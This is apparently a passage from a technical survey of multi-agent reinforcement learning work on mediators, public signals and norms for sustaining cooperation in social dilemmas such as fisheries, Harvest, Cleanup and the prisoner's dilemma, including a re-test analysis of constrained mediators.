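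Stag Hunt has a similar conflict. Two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but each can catch a rabbit alone. An agent that prefers rabbit gets a reward of 3 from a rabbit and at most 2 from a stag, so a recommender limited to advice that agents would willingly follow cannot advise it to hunt stag. If its partner prefers stag, their highest total reward is 5, from catching a stag together, but under this limit they get 4 from two rabbits. The limit at least partly explains the lower rewards in both games.

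In Chicken, no recommender can completely remove the gain from disobeying. Advice that a risk-averse pair would obey has one agent back down for a payoff of 1. If that agent had claimed to be a risk-taker, the recommender would have advised the other to back down, and the agent who lied could have dared and got 3. Tossing a coin to decide who backs down would give each agent 2 on average, which is still less than 3.

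In the traffic games, the recommender earned higher total rewards than the team methods. This could happen only if the team methods had not found the best policies, because they maximize total reward alone, while the recommender must also give advice that agents have no incentive to disobey. Guresti and colleagues suggest that the recommender explored better because its search for profitable deviations added experience that the team methods would rarely have collected.

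These results therefore do not show that advice drivers are willing to follow can achieve the lowest total delay. Suppose that ten drivers each choose once between two roads, with the delay functions used in the congestion games. The delay on the first road equals the fraction of drivers who take it, and the delay on the second is always 1. Total delay is lowest, at 7.5, when five drivers take each road. But any driver advised to take the second road could then reduce their delay from 1 to 0.6 by switching. Advice that no driver would gain by refusing has to send at least nine drivers down the first road, which makes total delay at least 9.1.

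### Punishing an agent that stays out

The recommender has a separate set of policies for when one agent refuses to report its type. Training reduces the reward that this agent can get against those policies, so the other agents learn to punish it. Guresti and colleagues acknowledge that the other agents may have no incentive to carry out the punishment.

In their version of Chicken, for example, the recommender can stop a risk-averse agent from refusing advice to back down only by having the other agent, the punisher, dare if the first refuses. But the recommender cannot tell whether the agent that refused is risk-averse or a risk-taker. A risk-taker will dare as well, and a risk-averse punisher then gets 0, although it could get 1 by backing down. If an agent expects the punisher to back down, it can refuse the advice and get 3.

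When an agent opted out under the team methods, the others only tried to earn as much as they could. With the recommender, they also learned to harm the agent that opted out. The smaller gains from opting out with the recommender may therefore come partly from making opting out worse rather than from making participation better.

Guresti and colleagues defend the design on the practical ground that the policies would be computer code, which agents could not easily change and retrain during play. But if agents cannot change their policies once the game starts, they can refuse a recommendation only at the start, and accepting it has much the same effect as delegating for a whole episode.

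No agent in these experiments decided whether to obey, so there is no obedience rate to compare with the opt-in rates of mediators. The gains show how much a selfish agent could earn by refusing. Guresti and colleagues calculated them exactly in the matrix games but estimated them in the traffic games with trained networks, which may have missed some profitable deviations.

They did not test a public goods game, Harvest or Cleanup. In a repeated public goods game whose state does not record earlier rounds, their recommender would have to advise every agent to withhold. Its policies depend only on types and the current state, so the other agents could not react when one withholds. Adding the previous round's contributions to the state would be enough to allow the one-round punishment described earlier.

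### Advice in Harvest and Cleanup

In Harvest and Cleanup, selfish play leaves some trace in the state, because stripped patches stay bare and waste builds up in the river. A recommended policy could respond to these changes even without a memory of who caused them.

The closest experiment in these games is in *Achieving Collective Welfare in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Suggestion Sharing* (Jin, Wei and Montana, 2024). Each agent learns a policy for itself and a suggested policy for every other agent, with no central recommender. It chooses its suggestions to increase its own return, within limits that keep them close to what the others do. Training also penalizes each agent for departing from the suggestions it receives.

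Jin and colleagues tested this in small versions of Cleanup and Harvest, with episodes of 100 steps and results averaged over five runs. Total reward was competitive with methods in which agents share their policy networks or their estimates of future reward. However, the agents were not free to ignore advice, because the penalty was part of what they learned to optimise. Performance fell sharply without the penalties. This suggests that advice alone was not enough, although removing the penalties also removed the limits that kept the advice close to the other agents' behaviour.

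Another of their tests, a pursuit game for two agents, distinguishes more clearly between giving advice and following it. Each agent gets −1 if both approach a target and −3 if neither does. If only one approaches, it gets −4 and the other gets 0. Staying away is better for each agent in any single step, whatever the other does. Each learned to advise the other to approach almost every time, which is what a selfish adviser would recommend. Both also learned to follow this advice, but they faced a penalty for refusing it. Jin and colleagues note that their method assumes agents share honest suggestions, and they leave deceptive ones to future work.

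Two other projects use public rules instead of learned recommendations. In *Normative Modules* (2024), language-model agents play a farming game in which a chieftain announces at each step which of five crops to harvest. An agent with an added module for learning norms was more likely than one without it to follow the chieftain that the group respected. But the game does not involve over-harvesting, and the group's goal is for everyone to harvest the same crop, so an agent that expects the others to obey has good reason to obey too.

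In *Altared Environments*, Trivedi et al. studied independent learners in games with conflicting interests. They added an altar, a feature of the environment that shows which actions the group will punish. Punishment changes the payoffs, unlike advice alone. In the three-agent public goods game, a fine of more than 1/3 for withholding would make contributing the better choice, and a recommender could then advise it even in a single round. An agent would still have to impose the fine, and if doing so lowers its own payoff, selfish agents may leave it to others.

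### Advice about whom to interact with

A recommender can also try to promote cooperation without telling anyone to cooperate. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained a planner that recommends which group members should be connected. They tested it with people, who could accept or reject each recommendation.

Groups of 16 played for real money over 15 rounds, without knowing when the game would end. In each round, a player either cooperated or defected with all their neighbours at once. Cooperating cost 0.05 per neighbour and gave each neighbour 0.10. A single connection was therefore worth the following to a player in each round:

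| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Player defects | 0.10 | 0 |

In a single round, a player always does better by defecting, so a device that players have an incentive to obey could not recommend cooperating. Advice about connections, however, can be in a player's interest. The planner almost always recommended connecting two cooperators, who both gain from the connection, and disconnecting two defectors, who lose nothing by breaking it.

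The planner also recommended 58% of the possible new connections between a cooperator and a defector, most often early in the game. Such a connection costs the cooperator 0.05 per round for as long as the neighbour defects, so a cooperator interested only in immediate payoff should refuse it. The main article does not report how often people accepted the planner's advice, but McKee and colleagues trained the planner with simulated players who could refuse. These players' chance of accepting depended on whether the planner proposed making or breaking a connection, and on whether the neighbour had just cooperated. The researchers fitted these chances to the behaviour of people in the comparison groups.

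Players in all conditions began by cooperating 69.5% of the time on average. The rates in the final round differed widely:

| Recommendations | Cooperation in the final round |
|---|---|
| None (fixed connections) | 42.8% |
| Random changes | 57.0% |
| Rules that connect cooperators and separate them from defectors | 61.2% |
| Learned planner | 77.7% |

The learned planner tended to give defectors small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators, rather than isolating them. McKee and colleagues then wrote a simple set of rules that imitated this approach, and new groups cooperated about as much under these rules as under the learned planner. Cooperation declined under another planner that created a similar number of connections without regard to who had cooperated, so the pattern of connections mattered, not just their number.

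The experiment by McKee and colleagues is the best evidence that learned advice can increase cooperation when people may refuse it, but the result may not hold for selfish learning agents. Defectors under the planner never earned less on average than cooperators, so McKee and colleagues conclude that short-term payoffs only partly explain why people cooperated. They think a sense of fairness and a tendency to conform are likely to be among the other reasons. Independent learners have neither unless their designers build them in. Players could reject individual recommendations but could not opt out of the planner altogether, and McKee and colleagues propose letting players do so in future experiments.

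## Shared signals and limited observation in harvesting games

The simplest correlation device is a public signal with no built-in meaning, such as a light that alternates between red and green. Danassis, Erden and Faltings gave learning agents such a signal in a simulated fishery in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021), and it often kept them from wiping out the fish. Unlike this signal, mediators require a lot of information about the agents. In an experiment with restaurant bookings, agents stopped delegating to a mediator that knew too little about their tastes. No study appears to have measured how much a mediator or its agents need to observe in Harvest or Cleanup.

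### How a meaningless signal can help

Suppose two agents share a patch. An agent that harvests alone gets 4, and the patch is full again at the next step. If both harvest, they get 2 each but damage the patch, which yields nothing at the next step and then recovers. Each agent therefore averages 1 per step if both harvest whenever they can, and 2 if they take turns.

Without a signal, the agents may not know whose turn it is. If each harvests at random, they do best by harvesting about 62% of the time, which gives each an average of only 1.24. Suppose instead that they can both see a light that alternates between red and green. If one agent happens to harvest more often on red, harvesting on red becomes less attractive to the other, which shifts towards green. That makes red even more attractive to the first agent. The agents can end up taking turns, although which agent gets which colour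 is a matter of chance.

Each agent also needs a reason to keep to its turn. Here, an agent that harvests on the other's turn gets 2 but then finds the patch empty on its own turn and loses 4. With three agents and three colours, this reason disappears. The third agent can harvest on the first agent's turn and get 2. The patch is then empty for the second agent but has recovered by the third agent's own turn, so the third agent collects 6 per cycle instead of 4.

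### The fishery experiment

In the fishery, each agent i chooses an effort e_i between 0 and 1 at every step. Let s be the current stock of fish and S the level at which the stock settles if nobody fishes. In the main experiments, the rules are

catch of agent i = e_i × s / (2S)

next stock = w × exp(1 − w/S), where w is the stock left after fishing

If the agents try to catch more than the whole stock, they divide it in proportion to their efforts. Each agent is rewarded only for its own catch, while the loss of stock affects everyone.

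Danassis and colleagues varied the abundance of fish with a multiplier, M, from 0.2 to 1.2. Above M = 1, the stock survives even if every agent always fishes at full effort. At lower values, the equations imply that the stock can survive steady fishing only if average effort stays below M. The largest sustainable catch comes at about 68% of that limit. If M is below about 0.63, full effort by everyone empties the fishery in a single step, so careless exploration can wipe out the stock.

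The groups had 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 agents. Each agent trained its own network with PPO on its own reward. It saw only the current signal and its own effort and reward from the previous step. It did not see the stock, the number of other agents or what they did. The signal usually cycled through as many values as there were agents, starting from a random value in each episode. In the comparison groups, the signal never changed. An episode ended after 500 steps or when the stock collapsed. The results are averages over eight training runs.

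The table compares some of the results with two benchmarks calculated from the equations. One is the selfish equilibrium, in which each agent chooses the constant effort that maximises its own long-run catch, given the others' efforts. The other, in the last column, is the highest total that any policy could sustain.

| Agents | M | Steps without / with signal | Total reward without signal | Total reward with signal | Selfish equilibrium | Highest sustainable total |
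|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 500 / 500 | 122 | 112 | 124 | 131 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 11 / 491 | 5 | 160 | 250 | 420 |
| 32 | 0.9 | 275 / 500 | 166 | 637 | 860 | 3,760 |
| 64 | 0.9 | 53 / 500 | 101 | 1,517 | 950 | 7,530 |
| 64 | 1.2 | 500 / 500 | 8,368 | 9,901 | 8,500 | 10,000 |

Danassis and colleagues report that the signal raised total reward by 258% on average and by up to 3,306%. The largest increase comes from the second row, where the agents without a signal destroyed the fishery almost at once. The signal also widened the range of M in which agents avoided collapse, by 46% on average. However, two agents did slightly worse with the signal at M = 0.5, and 16 agents showed no clear difference at 0.6 or 0.7.

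The signal affected learning speed in a similar way. Up to M = 1, agents with the signal settled on stable behaviour 13% faster on average. Above that, they took 14% longer, perhaps because agents that cannot destroy the stock have less need to coordinate.

The signal greatly helped agents avoid collapse but often left them far from the best outcome. The groups of eight and 32 in the table earned less with the signal than they would have in the selfish equilibrium. The signal seems to have solved a learning problem there, but not the conflict of interest. Agents could in principle do just as well by fishing at a steady effort as by taking turns, because the stock responds only to their total catch.

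### What the agents learned to do

In one run with four agents and M = 0.5, two agents fished on the first and third signal values and the other two on the second and fourth. Without the signal, all four fished at every step, with an average effort of about 40%. Two agents with a three-valued signal took turns fishing on the first two values and both rested on the third, which gave the stock time to recover.

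To look for such patterns in larger groups, Danassis and colleagues sorted agents by effort, counting an agent as active if its effort was at least two-thirds of the maximum. With the signal, 28% to 44% of agents were active at any step. Without it, most agents in groups of eight and 16 fished at moderate effort, and all agents in groups of 32 and 64 were active. This contrast partly reflects the choice of settings, because the researchers measured each group at the lowest M where it avoided depletion. For the large groups without a signal, that M was close to the level at which everyone can safely fish at full effort.

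The number of signal values does not have to match the number of agents, so a designer need not know how many agents there are. With 32 agents, a signal with 16 values raised total reward by 263% on average, and one with 48 values raised it by 474%. The choice of learning algorithm mattered more. When Danassis and colleagues used an alternative algorithm, DDPG, they found no sustainable policies in any setting, with or without the signal.

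### Whether one agent could gain by deviating

Danassis and colleagues checked how fairly the agents shared the catch. Groups scored above 0.97 on the Jain index, where 1 means perfect equality, both with and without the signal, so no agent was exploiting the others to any great extent. The researchers did not test whether a single agent could earn more by ignoring the learned turns, so such exploitation may still have been possible.

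The equations suggest that the temptation would be large in big groups. Suppose that M = 0.5 and everyone fishes at the effort that gives the group its largest lasting catch, about 34%. One agent then switches to the constant effort that is best for itself, and the others don't react:

| Agents | Deviator's best effort | Change in its long-run catch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | +6% |
| 8 | 96% | +91% |
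| 64 | 100% | +183% |

With two agents, a deviator that fished at full effort would destroy the stock and its own income. In a group of 64, the same deviator hardly changes the stock, and the others bear nearly all of the loss. This is the same problem as in the example with three harvesters.

The group of 64 agents at M = 1.2 earned more with the signal than in the selfish equilibrium. To earn 9,901, its agents must have fished at roughly 80% of full effort. An agent that raised its effort to 100% would catch about a fifth more if the others kept theirs the same. The agents could have discovered this during training, so either they missed it or the others would have responded in a way that made it unprofitable. Freezing 63 of the agents and training the last one further could show which.

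### Public rules and visible marks

A public signal can also communicate a rule. Trivedi et al. tested their altar with 16 independent learners in a version of Allelopathic Harvest, a game in which agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Berries ripen faster when more of them are the same colour. Half of the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green, so they disagree about which colour to plant. Agents get no reward for planting, so each also has an incentive to leave it to others.

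Agents can fine each other 10, and the experiment had three versions:

| Version | What the agent imposing the fine receives | Can agents see the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Free sanctioning | 0 | There is no rule |
| Hidden rule | +10 for fining an agent not marked red, −10 for fining one marked red | No |
| Altar | The same as under the hidden rule | Yes, after stepping on the altar |

The group with the altar earned the most, and the group with free sanctioning earned the least. These totals include rewards for berries and losses from being fined, but not rewards for imposing fines. More than 95% of the berries became red under both rules, but the group with the hidden rule had more free-riders, and its agents gradually stopped fining anyone. Correct fines became more frequent during training in the group with the altar.

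Comparing the hidden rule with the altar is useful because the payoffs are the same and only the agents' information differs. But the altar showed red throughout, so agents could have learned the same rule from the payments alone. Trivedi et al. suggest that seeing the altar helped agents connect the rule with those payments. Their description of the training doesn't mention repeated runs, so chance may also explain some of the difference. A rule that changed between episodes would be a stronger test, because agents would need the altar to know which colour to plant.

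The altar also depends on two kinds of help from the environment. The environment rewards agents for imposing correct fines, so they have no reason to leave the job to others. It also marks each agent with the colour it last planted, and an agent that eats without planting may turn grey, so everyone nearby can see who has broken the rule. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), agents that eat a forbidden berry also change colour, and others can then punish them.

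Agents can also learn a rule that nobody announces, as in two studies that have no mediator. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), each agent learns what its group punishes and receives an extra internal reward for punishing the same things. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) uses a setting closer to Harvest and Cleanup, with apples that grow back, a river that needs cleaning, and visibly marked territories and roles. Experienced agents begin with a strong belief in a set of norms, which newcomers have to learn.

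No published experiment appears to have tested a mediator to which players can delegate their actions in Harvest. In the common-pool game of *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), a learned third party instead divides a pool among four players, and each decides how much of their share to return. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends this approach to networks in which every participant is also a local pool. The players control their own actions but cannot obtain the resource without the third party.

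### What each device must see

The devices tested so far differ greatly in the information they use:

| Device | Information used during play | Information used beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Common signal | None | None |
| Altar | None, but agents need to see who broke the rule | The rule to display |
| Mediator in *CoopEval* | The number of agents that delegate | The game's payoffs |
| Mediator of Ivanov and colleagues | Who has delegated and what those agents observe | Every agent's observations and rewards |
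| Leader-choosing mediator of Dodwadmath and Maghsudi | The state of the game and all agents' past rewards | Estimates of each agent's future reward |
| Pareto mediator in one-step games | All submitted actions, including those of outsiders | The payoffs of every agent that might delegate |
| Pareto mediator in Cleanup | Whether both agents delegated, and the view its policy needs to play | Both agents' rewards |

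The one-step Pareto mediator needs the most information. To ensure that no delegating agent is worse off, it needs the payoff each would have received from the submitted actions, which depends on what the agents that don't delegate do. It must also predict each delegating agent's payoff from every alternative it evaluates. In a gridworld, it would have to predict the results of whole policies over hundreds of steps. McAleer and colleagues avoided this in Cleanup by using a fixed cooperative policy.

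Ivanov and colleagues' mediator acts on much less information, but training its critic requires every agent's rewards. It therefore suits settings where a designer can train the mediator and the agents together in a simulator. It would be harder to train among people or companies that keep their payoffs private.

Agents might delegate to a mediator simply because it sees more than they do. Ivanov and colleagues considered showing their mediator the full state or every agent's observations, and they point out that this would give agents a further incentive to delegate. Even without that access, a mediator in a gridworld could gain an advantage by combining several members' views, since one might see the river and another the orchard. A high opt-in rate could then reflect the mediator's better information, even if the mediator does nothing about free-riding.

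### A mediator that misjudges its agents

McAleer and colleagues tested what happens when a mediator has poor estimates of the agents' payoffs. In their experiment, agents book tables at 300 restaurants, each with room for between one and ten diners. If too many agents choose the same restaurant, a random selection of them gets to eat there and the others get nothing. The mediator predicts each agent's tastes with a simple recommender system built from Yelp reviews of restaurants in Massachusetts. An agent's actual payoff from eating at restaurant r is

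u_i(r) = predicted rating + α × private taste

The private taste is a random number between 0 and 1 that the mediator never observes. The predictions are perfect when α = 0, but private tastes matter more than the predictions when α = 2.

After all agents have chosen, the Pareto mediator keeps the outsiders' bookings fixed and assigns the delegating agents to the remaining places in the way that maximises their total predicted payoff. It never moves an agent to a restaurant that it predicts the agent will like less. The agents are simple learners that mostly repeat the choice that has given the highest payoff and experiment less over time. McAleer and colleagues also calculated the result of central planning, in which the same system assigns every agent to a restaurant, whether or not the agent agrees.

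| | Accurate predictions (α = 0) | Poor predictions (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward compared with central planning | Nearly the same | Much higher |
| Total reward compared with no mediator | Higher | Higher |

When the mediator's predictions were poor, agents learned not to delegate. The mediator's guarantee that no delegating agent will be worse off applies only to the payoffs it predicts. Suppose it rates one restaurant 0.6 and another 0.7 for an agent whose private tastes for them are 0.9 and 0.1. The mediator would move the agent to the second restaurant, reducing the agent's actual payoff from 2.4 to 0.9. An agent that experiences this often enough will choose for itself, whereas a central planner would keep making the same mistake.

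The freedom to refuse therefore protects agents from a mediator that does not understand them, but only if they can learn what they would get without the mediator. That was easy here because they faced the same choice many times.

The experiment also shows that a low opt-in rate can have different causes. Agents refused the mediator in the public goods games because they could profit from a coalition's cooperation, and in the restaurant game because the mediator chose badly for them. Withholding cooperation from outsiders would deter free-riders but would not improve the mediator's predictions. The refusing agents' earnings can help distinguish the two cases. A free-rider earns more than the coalition's members, while an agent avoiding a poor mediator may earn no more than it would if there were no mediator.

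### Why defection is hard to detect

In the public goods game, a single number shows how many agents contributed. In Harvest, an agent that finds a bare patch can't tell who stripped it if it didn't see it happen. In Cleanup, an agent in the orchard may be unable to see the river, so it may not know whether another agent there is free-riding or has just finished its turn at cleaning. The effects of defection also take time to appear, since waste builds up gradually and apples grow back partly by chance.

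In the fishery, even accurate information about the resource may not be enough. Agents cannot see the stock, but an agent that has just fished can work it out, because its catch divided by its effort is proportional to the stock. It still cannot tell who caused a decline. In the example with M = 0.5, one agent that switches to full effort lowers the long-run stock by 35% in a group of eight, but by only 3% in a group of 64. The other agents could easily mistake a 3% drop for ordinary variation. If they responded by fishing more, they would harm everyone, including those who had kept to their turns.

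Poor detection weakens any device that relies on later punishment. In the repeated public goods game with three agents, one round of punishment is enough to deter withholding if δ, the probability of another round, is at least 1/3. That assumes the others always notice. If they notice a violation with probability d, the condition becomes

δ × d ≥ 1/3

With δ = 0.9, a single round of punishment can deter violations only if the other players notice at least 37% of them. If they notice fewer than a third, one round cannot be enough, however long the game is likely to last. False alarms do further harm by triggering punishment when nobody has withheld.

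A mediator avoids much of this problem because it can respond to a refusal using only the list of members, without observing the river. But the list does not show how outsiders behave, so a mediator that relies on it cannot distinguish an agent that refuses and cleans the river anyway from one that refuses and eats apples. To treat them differently, the mediator would have to observe what outsiders do, or at least their effect on the shared resource.

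### Experiments that change only the information

Few experiments have varied information while keeping everything else fixed. Danassis and colleagues come close, since their agents had the same rewards and learning algorithm with and without the signal. The signal helped agents coordinate but contained no information about the stock or each other. Trivedi et al. varied whether agents could see the rule, but the marks that revealed violations were present throughout. In the restaurant experiment, raising α made the mediator's predictions worse but also changed the agents' actual payoffs. The comparison with central planning is therefore fair for each value of α, but the difference between the two values is not due to information alone.

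*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) tests whether agents aim for a cap on requests when they can see it, even if they need less. Four agents share 100 units of computing capacity. Each sees the needs of all four and submits one request. The system caps every request at 30 in both versions of the experiment, but agents can see the number in only one of them. The results indicate that information alone can change what agents do. More openness is therefore not always better, because agents can treat a visible limit as a target.

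No comparable experiment appears to exist for mediators in Harvest or Cleanup. One could keep the map, rewards and training the same while separately varying how far the agents can see and what the mediator sees (only the list of members, their combined views, or the whole map). A control group should receive the mediator's information while playing for themselves. If the control group still over-harvested and the agents with a mediator did not, better information alone could not explain the difference.

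## Training regimes and the independent re-test of learned mediators

Zhu and colleagues ran the mediator code released by Ivanov and colleagues on a new prisoner's dilemma. The naive mediator came second among the methods they compared, but the constrained mediator settled on neither cooperation nor defection. The cause must lie in the training rather than in conflicting incentives, because agents in the two-agent prisoner's dilemma have no reason to refuse a mediator that has learned the right policy. It is therefore important to know how much the earlier results also depended on training.

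### Training the mediator before or alongside the agents

McAleer and colleagues trained their Cleanup mediator's policies first and then froze them, whereas Ivanov and colleagues trained the mediator and the agents together. Freezing the mediator tests whether agents learn to accept a fixed offer. Joint training also tests whether the mediator can learn an acceptable offer while the agents' behaviour is still changing.

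Freezing a mediator's policy makes its threats more credible. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that a leader that can be retrained is not committed to its policy. A jointly trained mediator might withhold contributions from an incomplete coalition at one point in training and stop after further training.

However, joint training can correct small errors that freezing would make permanent. In the three-agent public goods game, the constrained mediator's learned probability of 0.774 for a coalition of two is slightly too high if both members always delegate. If a designer froze this mediator and trained new agents, one permanent free-rider would be an equilibrium, with a group reward of 0.52 instead of the 0.89 that the jointly trained group achieved. A mediator that will be frozen therefore needs a safety margin. At a probability of 0.7, for example, refusing to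 join would bring only 0.93, less than joining would, and each member of a coalition of two would lose less than 0.02 compared with the ideal policy.

*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows one way to test a frozen mediator. A principal, which pays agents for their actions, first learned in a two-player coin-collecting game. New agents then learned independently and from scratch against the trained principal. Total reward stayed close to its level in training, and the agents followed the principal's recommendations in about 80% to 90% of states. On a smaller map, good performance required small extra payments, which serve the same purpose as the margin above. Ivanov and colleagues report results only for agents that learned alongside their mediator.

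### How learners disturb each other

When several agents learn at once, the best action for each keeps changing even though the rules of the game do not. Researchers call this non-stationarity. In the prisoner's dilemma of Ivanov and colleagues, let p be the probability that the other agent delegates. Let q₁ be the probability that the mediator cooperates for a lone delegator, and q₂ the probability that it cooperates for each of two. Delegating instead of defecting changes an agent's expected payoff by

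2p × q₂ − (5 + 2p) × q₁

At the start of training, agents choose each of their three actions about a third of the time and the mediator cooperates about half the time, so delegating lowers an agent's payoff by 2.5. Once the mediator cooperates only for a full coalition and the other agent always delegates, delegating raises its payoff by 2, so what the agent learned early about delegation no longer holds.

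Agents could give up on delegating before the mediator has become worth joining. The bonus for unpredictable behaviour, known as an entropy bonus, helps prevent this. An agent that maximises reward plus the bonus chooses each action with a probability proportional to

exp(expected reward / strength of the bonus)

When the bonus has a strength of 1, an agent that loses 2.5 by delegating still delegates about 8% as often as it defects. At 0.001, it practically never delegates. If the bonus falls too early, the mediator may encounter too few full coalitions to learn how to treat them.

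Freezing the mediator removes only part of the problem, because the agents still have to adapt to each other. The constrained mediator adds to the problem, because its goal changes during training as the weights on the agents' rewards change. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a weight as a learned penalty for violating a constraint and warns that this kind of training can oscillate. The penalty may keep rising until the policy has overcorrected, then fall until the violation returns.

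But changing behaviour can also help. Ivanov and colleagues attribute their mediator's staying close to the right probability to the agents' constant search for ways to exploit it. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi tested whether their leader-choosing mediator needed a more stable environment. In one version, the mediator and the agents took turns learning, so that each faced fixed policies while it learned. In the other, they all learned at once. Both versions reached similar results in two repeated matrix games, with two and with four players. Simultaneous learning is therefore not always a serious obstacle, although these learners used tables of values instead of neural networks, and their mediator had no changing weights.

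### Settings and number of runs

The original experiments and the re-test used these settings:

| | Original prisoner's dilemma | Original one-step public goods game | Re-test prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained mediator included | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training iterations | 2,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Learning rate of the agents' policies | 0.0004 | 0.001 | 0.0004 |
| Learning rate of the mediator's policy | 0.0008 | 0.001 | 0.0004 (the only policy rate listed) |
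| Entropy bonus at the start | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Lowest entropy bonus | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Units in each hidden layer | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Training runs | 50 | 10 | 10 |

The networks are tiny. This matters little in a one-step game, where agents always observe the same thing, but it means the results provide little evidence about training a mediator to interpret a map.

The mediator's task was also simpler in the public goods game because the mediator considered only the size of the coalition. With ten agents, it had ten cases to learn instead of 1,023. A mediator in Cleanup could not use this shortcut because an agent at the river and one in the orchard are not interchangeable.

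Giving every agent its own networks adds to non-stationarity. Ivanov and colleagues also changed the entropy schedule and learning rates from game to game and did not report how performance varied with these settings within a game. A difference in results between two games may therefore be partly due to the different settings.

The number of runs limits what one can conclude about a method's reliability. If a method succeeds in all ten of ten runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. With 50 successes in 50 runs, that upper limit is 6%. The constrained mediator's public goods results rest on only ten runs for each group size.

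### What the re-test found

In the re-test's prisoner's dilemma, two agents that cooperate get −1 each and two that defect get −2 each. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives the other 2, whatever the other does. In the original game, cooperating costs 5 and gives the other 7. The conflict of interest is therefore milder in the re-test, where the temptation to defect equals the gain from mutual cooperation, than in the original, where it is 2.5 times that gain.

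Zhu and colleagues compared both mediators with ordinary independent learners, a payment-contract method and their own commitment protocol, in which agents agree on a plan without a mediator. Only agents using the protocol cooperated fully, for a total reward of −2, and the naive mediator came next. This ranking is compatible with the original results, because Ivanov and colleagues' reported delegation and cooperation rates would give a total of about −2.2 in the new game.

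The independent learners and the agents with contracts ended in mutual defection. Christoffersen and colleagues had achieved full cooperation with contracts in their own prisoner's dilemma, but Zhu and colleagues explain that the contract method they tested lacked rules designed for this game. Both contracts and the constrained mediator therefore performed worse here than related methods had in their designers' experiments.

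They also tested a 16-step game in which two agents start at opposite ends of a row of four cells. At each step, an agent earns 1 for every cell it has advanced and loses 2 for every cell the other has advanced. If both stay at their starting points, they earn nothing. If both advance as far as possible, each loses more than 40 over the game. The agents learned to stay at their starting points with the commitment protocol, but not with either mediator.

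A naive mediator should have been enough in this game too. It could keep both agents at home when both delegated, and advance for an agent that delegated alone. An agent that refused to delegate for one step and advanced would gain 1 from its own move but lose 2 from the other agent's move.

The protocol also did better than the mediators in the 16-step game where one agent can give up 1 so that the other gains 2. A mediator could match the protocol's result by tossing a coin at each step to decide who makes the sacrifice, which would give each agent 0.5 on average. But a mediator that chooses each member's action separately, as in the general design of Ivanov and colleagues, can't coordinate the two choices. If it treats both agents alike, it can get them at most 0.25 each.

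### Why the constrained mediator may have failed

Zhu and colleagues suggest two causes. First, each agent treats the others as part of a fixed environment, so its estimates of future reward become inaccurate as the others learn. Second, the changing weights shift the mediator's objective throughout training. The first problem also affects the naive mediator's agents, so it cannot by itself explain why the constrained mediator did worse. The second cannot explain the failure in the row of cells, because the naive mediator also failed there and has no such weights.

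The mediator's training formula suggests how inaccurate estimates and changing weights could combine to cause the failure. When the mediator chooses an action for member i of a full coalition, it maximises the members' total reward plus λ_i times member i's own reward. In the re-test's prisoner's dilemma, cooperating for member i changes this objective by

−1 + 2 − λ_i × 1 = 1 − λ_i

If λ_i rises above 1, the mediator does better by defecting for member i. The weight is meant to make joining more attractive, but if both members' weights exceed 1, the mediator defects for both and they lose the benefit of joining.

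This happens because the formula includes only the constraint of the member whose action the mediator is choosing. Ivanov and colleagues left out the other members' constraints to make it easier to link each action to its effects. If the formula included both members' constraints with equal weights λ, cooperating would change the objective by 1 + λ, so higher weights would encourage cooperation.

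The limit on λ depends on how much one member's cooperation adds to the coalition's total and how much it costs that member:

| Game | Gain for the full coalition | Cost to the member | Highest λ compatible with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Re-test prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Public goods, N = 3 and n = 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 3 |
| Public goods, N = 10 and n = 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
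| Public goods, N = 25 and n = 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 5 |

The re-test's game has a lower limit than any of the public goods games in which the constrained mediator succeeded. If a weight starts at 1 (its logarithm at zero), the mediator in the re-test is initially indifferent between cooperating and defecting on behalf of a full coalition.

Training may then raise the weight, for example when agents that refuse have learned to defect but the mediator still cooperates half the time for every coalition. In that case, if the other agent delegates, an agent gets −1.5 by joining and −1 by refusing. With this difference in reward and the original step size of 0.001, 500 updates increase the weight by 28%. If the mediator then stops cooperating entirely, an agent gets the same reward whether it joins or refuses, so the constraint no longer changes the weight and the mediator can remain stuck at defection.

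With accurate estimates, the mediator should usually avoid this trap. Once it defects for an agent that delegates alone and at least sometimes cooperates when two delegate, agents do better inside the coalition, so the weight falls. But if the critic overestimates what agents would earn outside, the weight can keep rising when it should fall. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) studies a related mediator that recommends actions while still learning the players' payoffs. The paper's error bounds likewise depend partly on how accurately the mediator has learned what players gain by deviating.

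As in the public goods games, the average over ten runs may also hide a mixture of successes and failures.

The following experiments could help separate poor settings from a flaw in the method:

| Change to the re-test | What it would suggest if cooperation returned |
|---|---|
| Restore the original learning rates | The mediator learned too slowly relative to the agents |
| Include every member's constraint when choosing each action | The simplified objective caused the failure |
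| Change the weights more slowly | The objective moved faster than the mediator could follow |
| Let the agents' critics observe everyone's actions during training | Poor reward estimates caused the failure |

*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) already updates its weights more slowly than its policies. Damping the weights' movement is another option. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes instability as a widely recognised problem even with a single weight, and cites a controller designed to reduce it. Recording the weights during each run would be simpler still, and would show whether they had risen above 1 before the mediator stopped cooperating.

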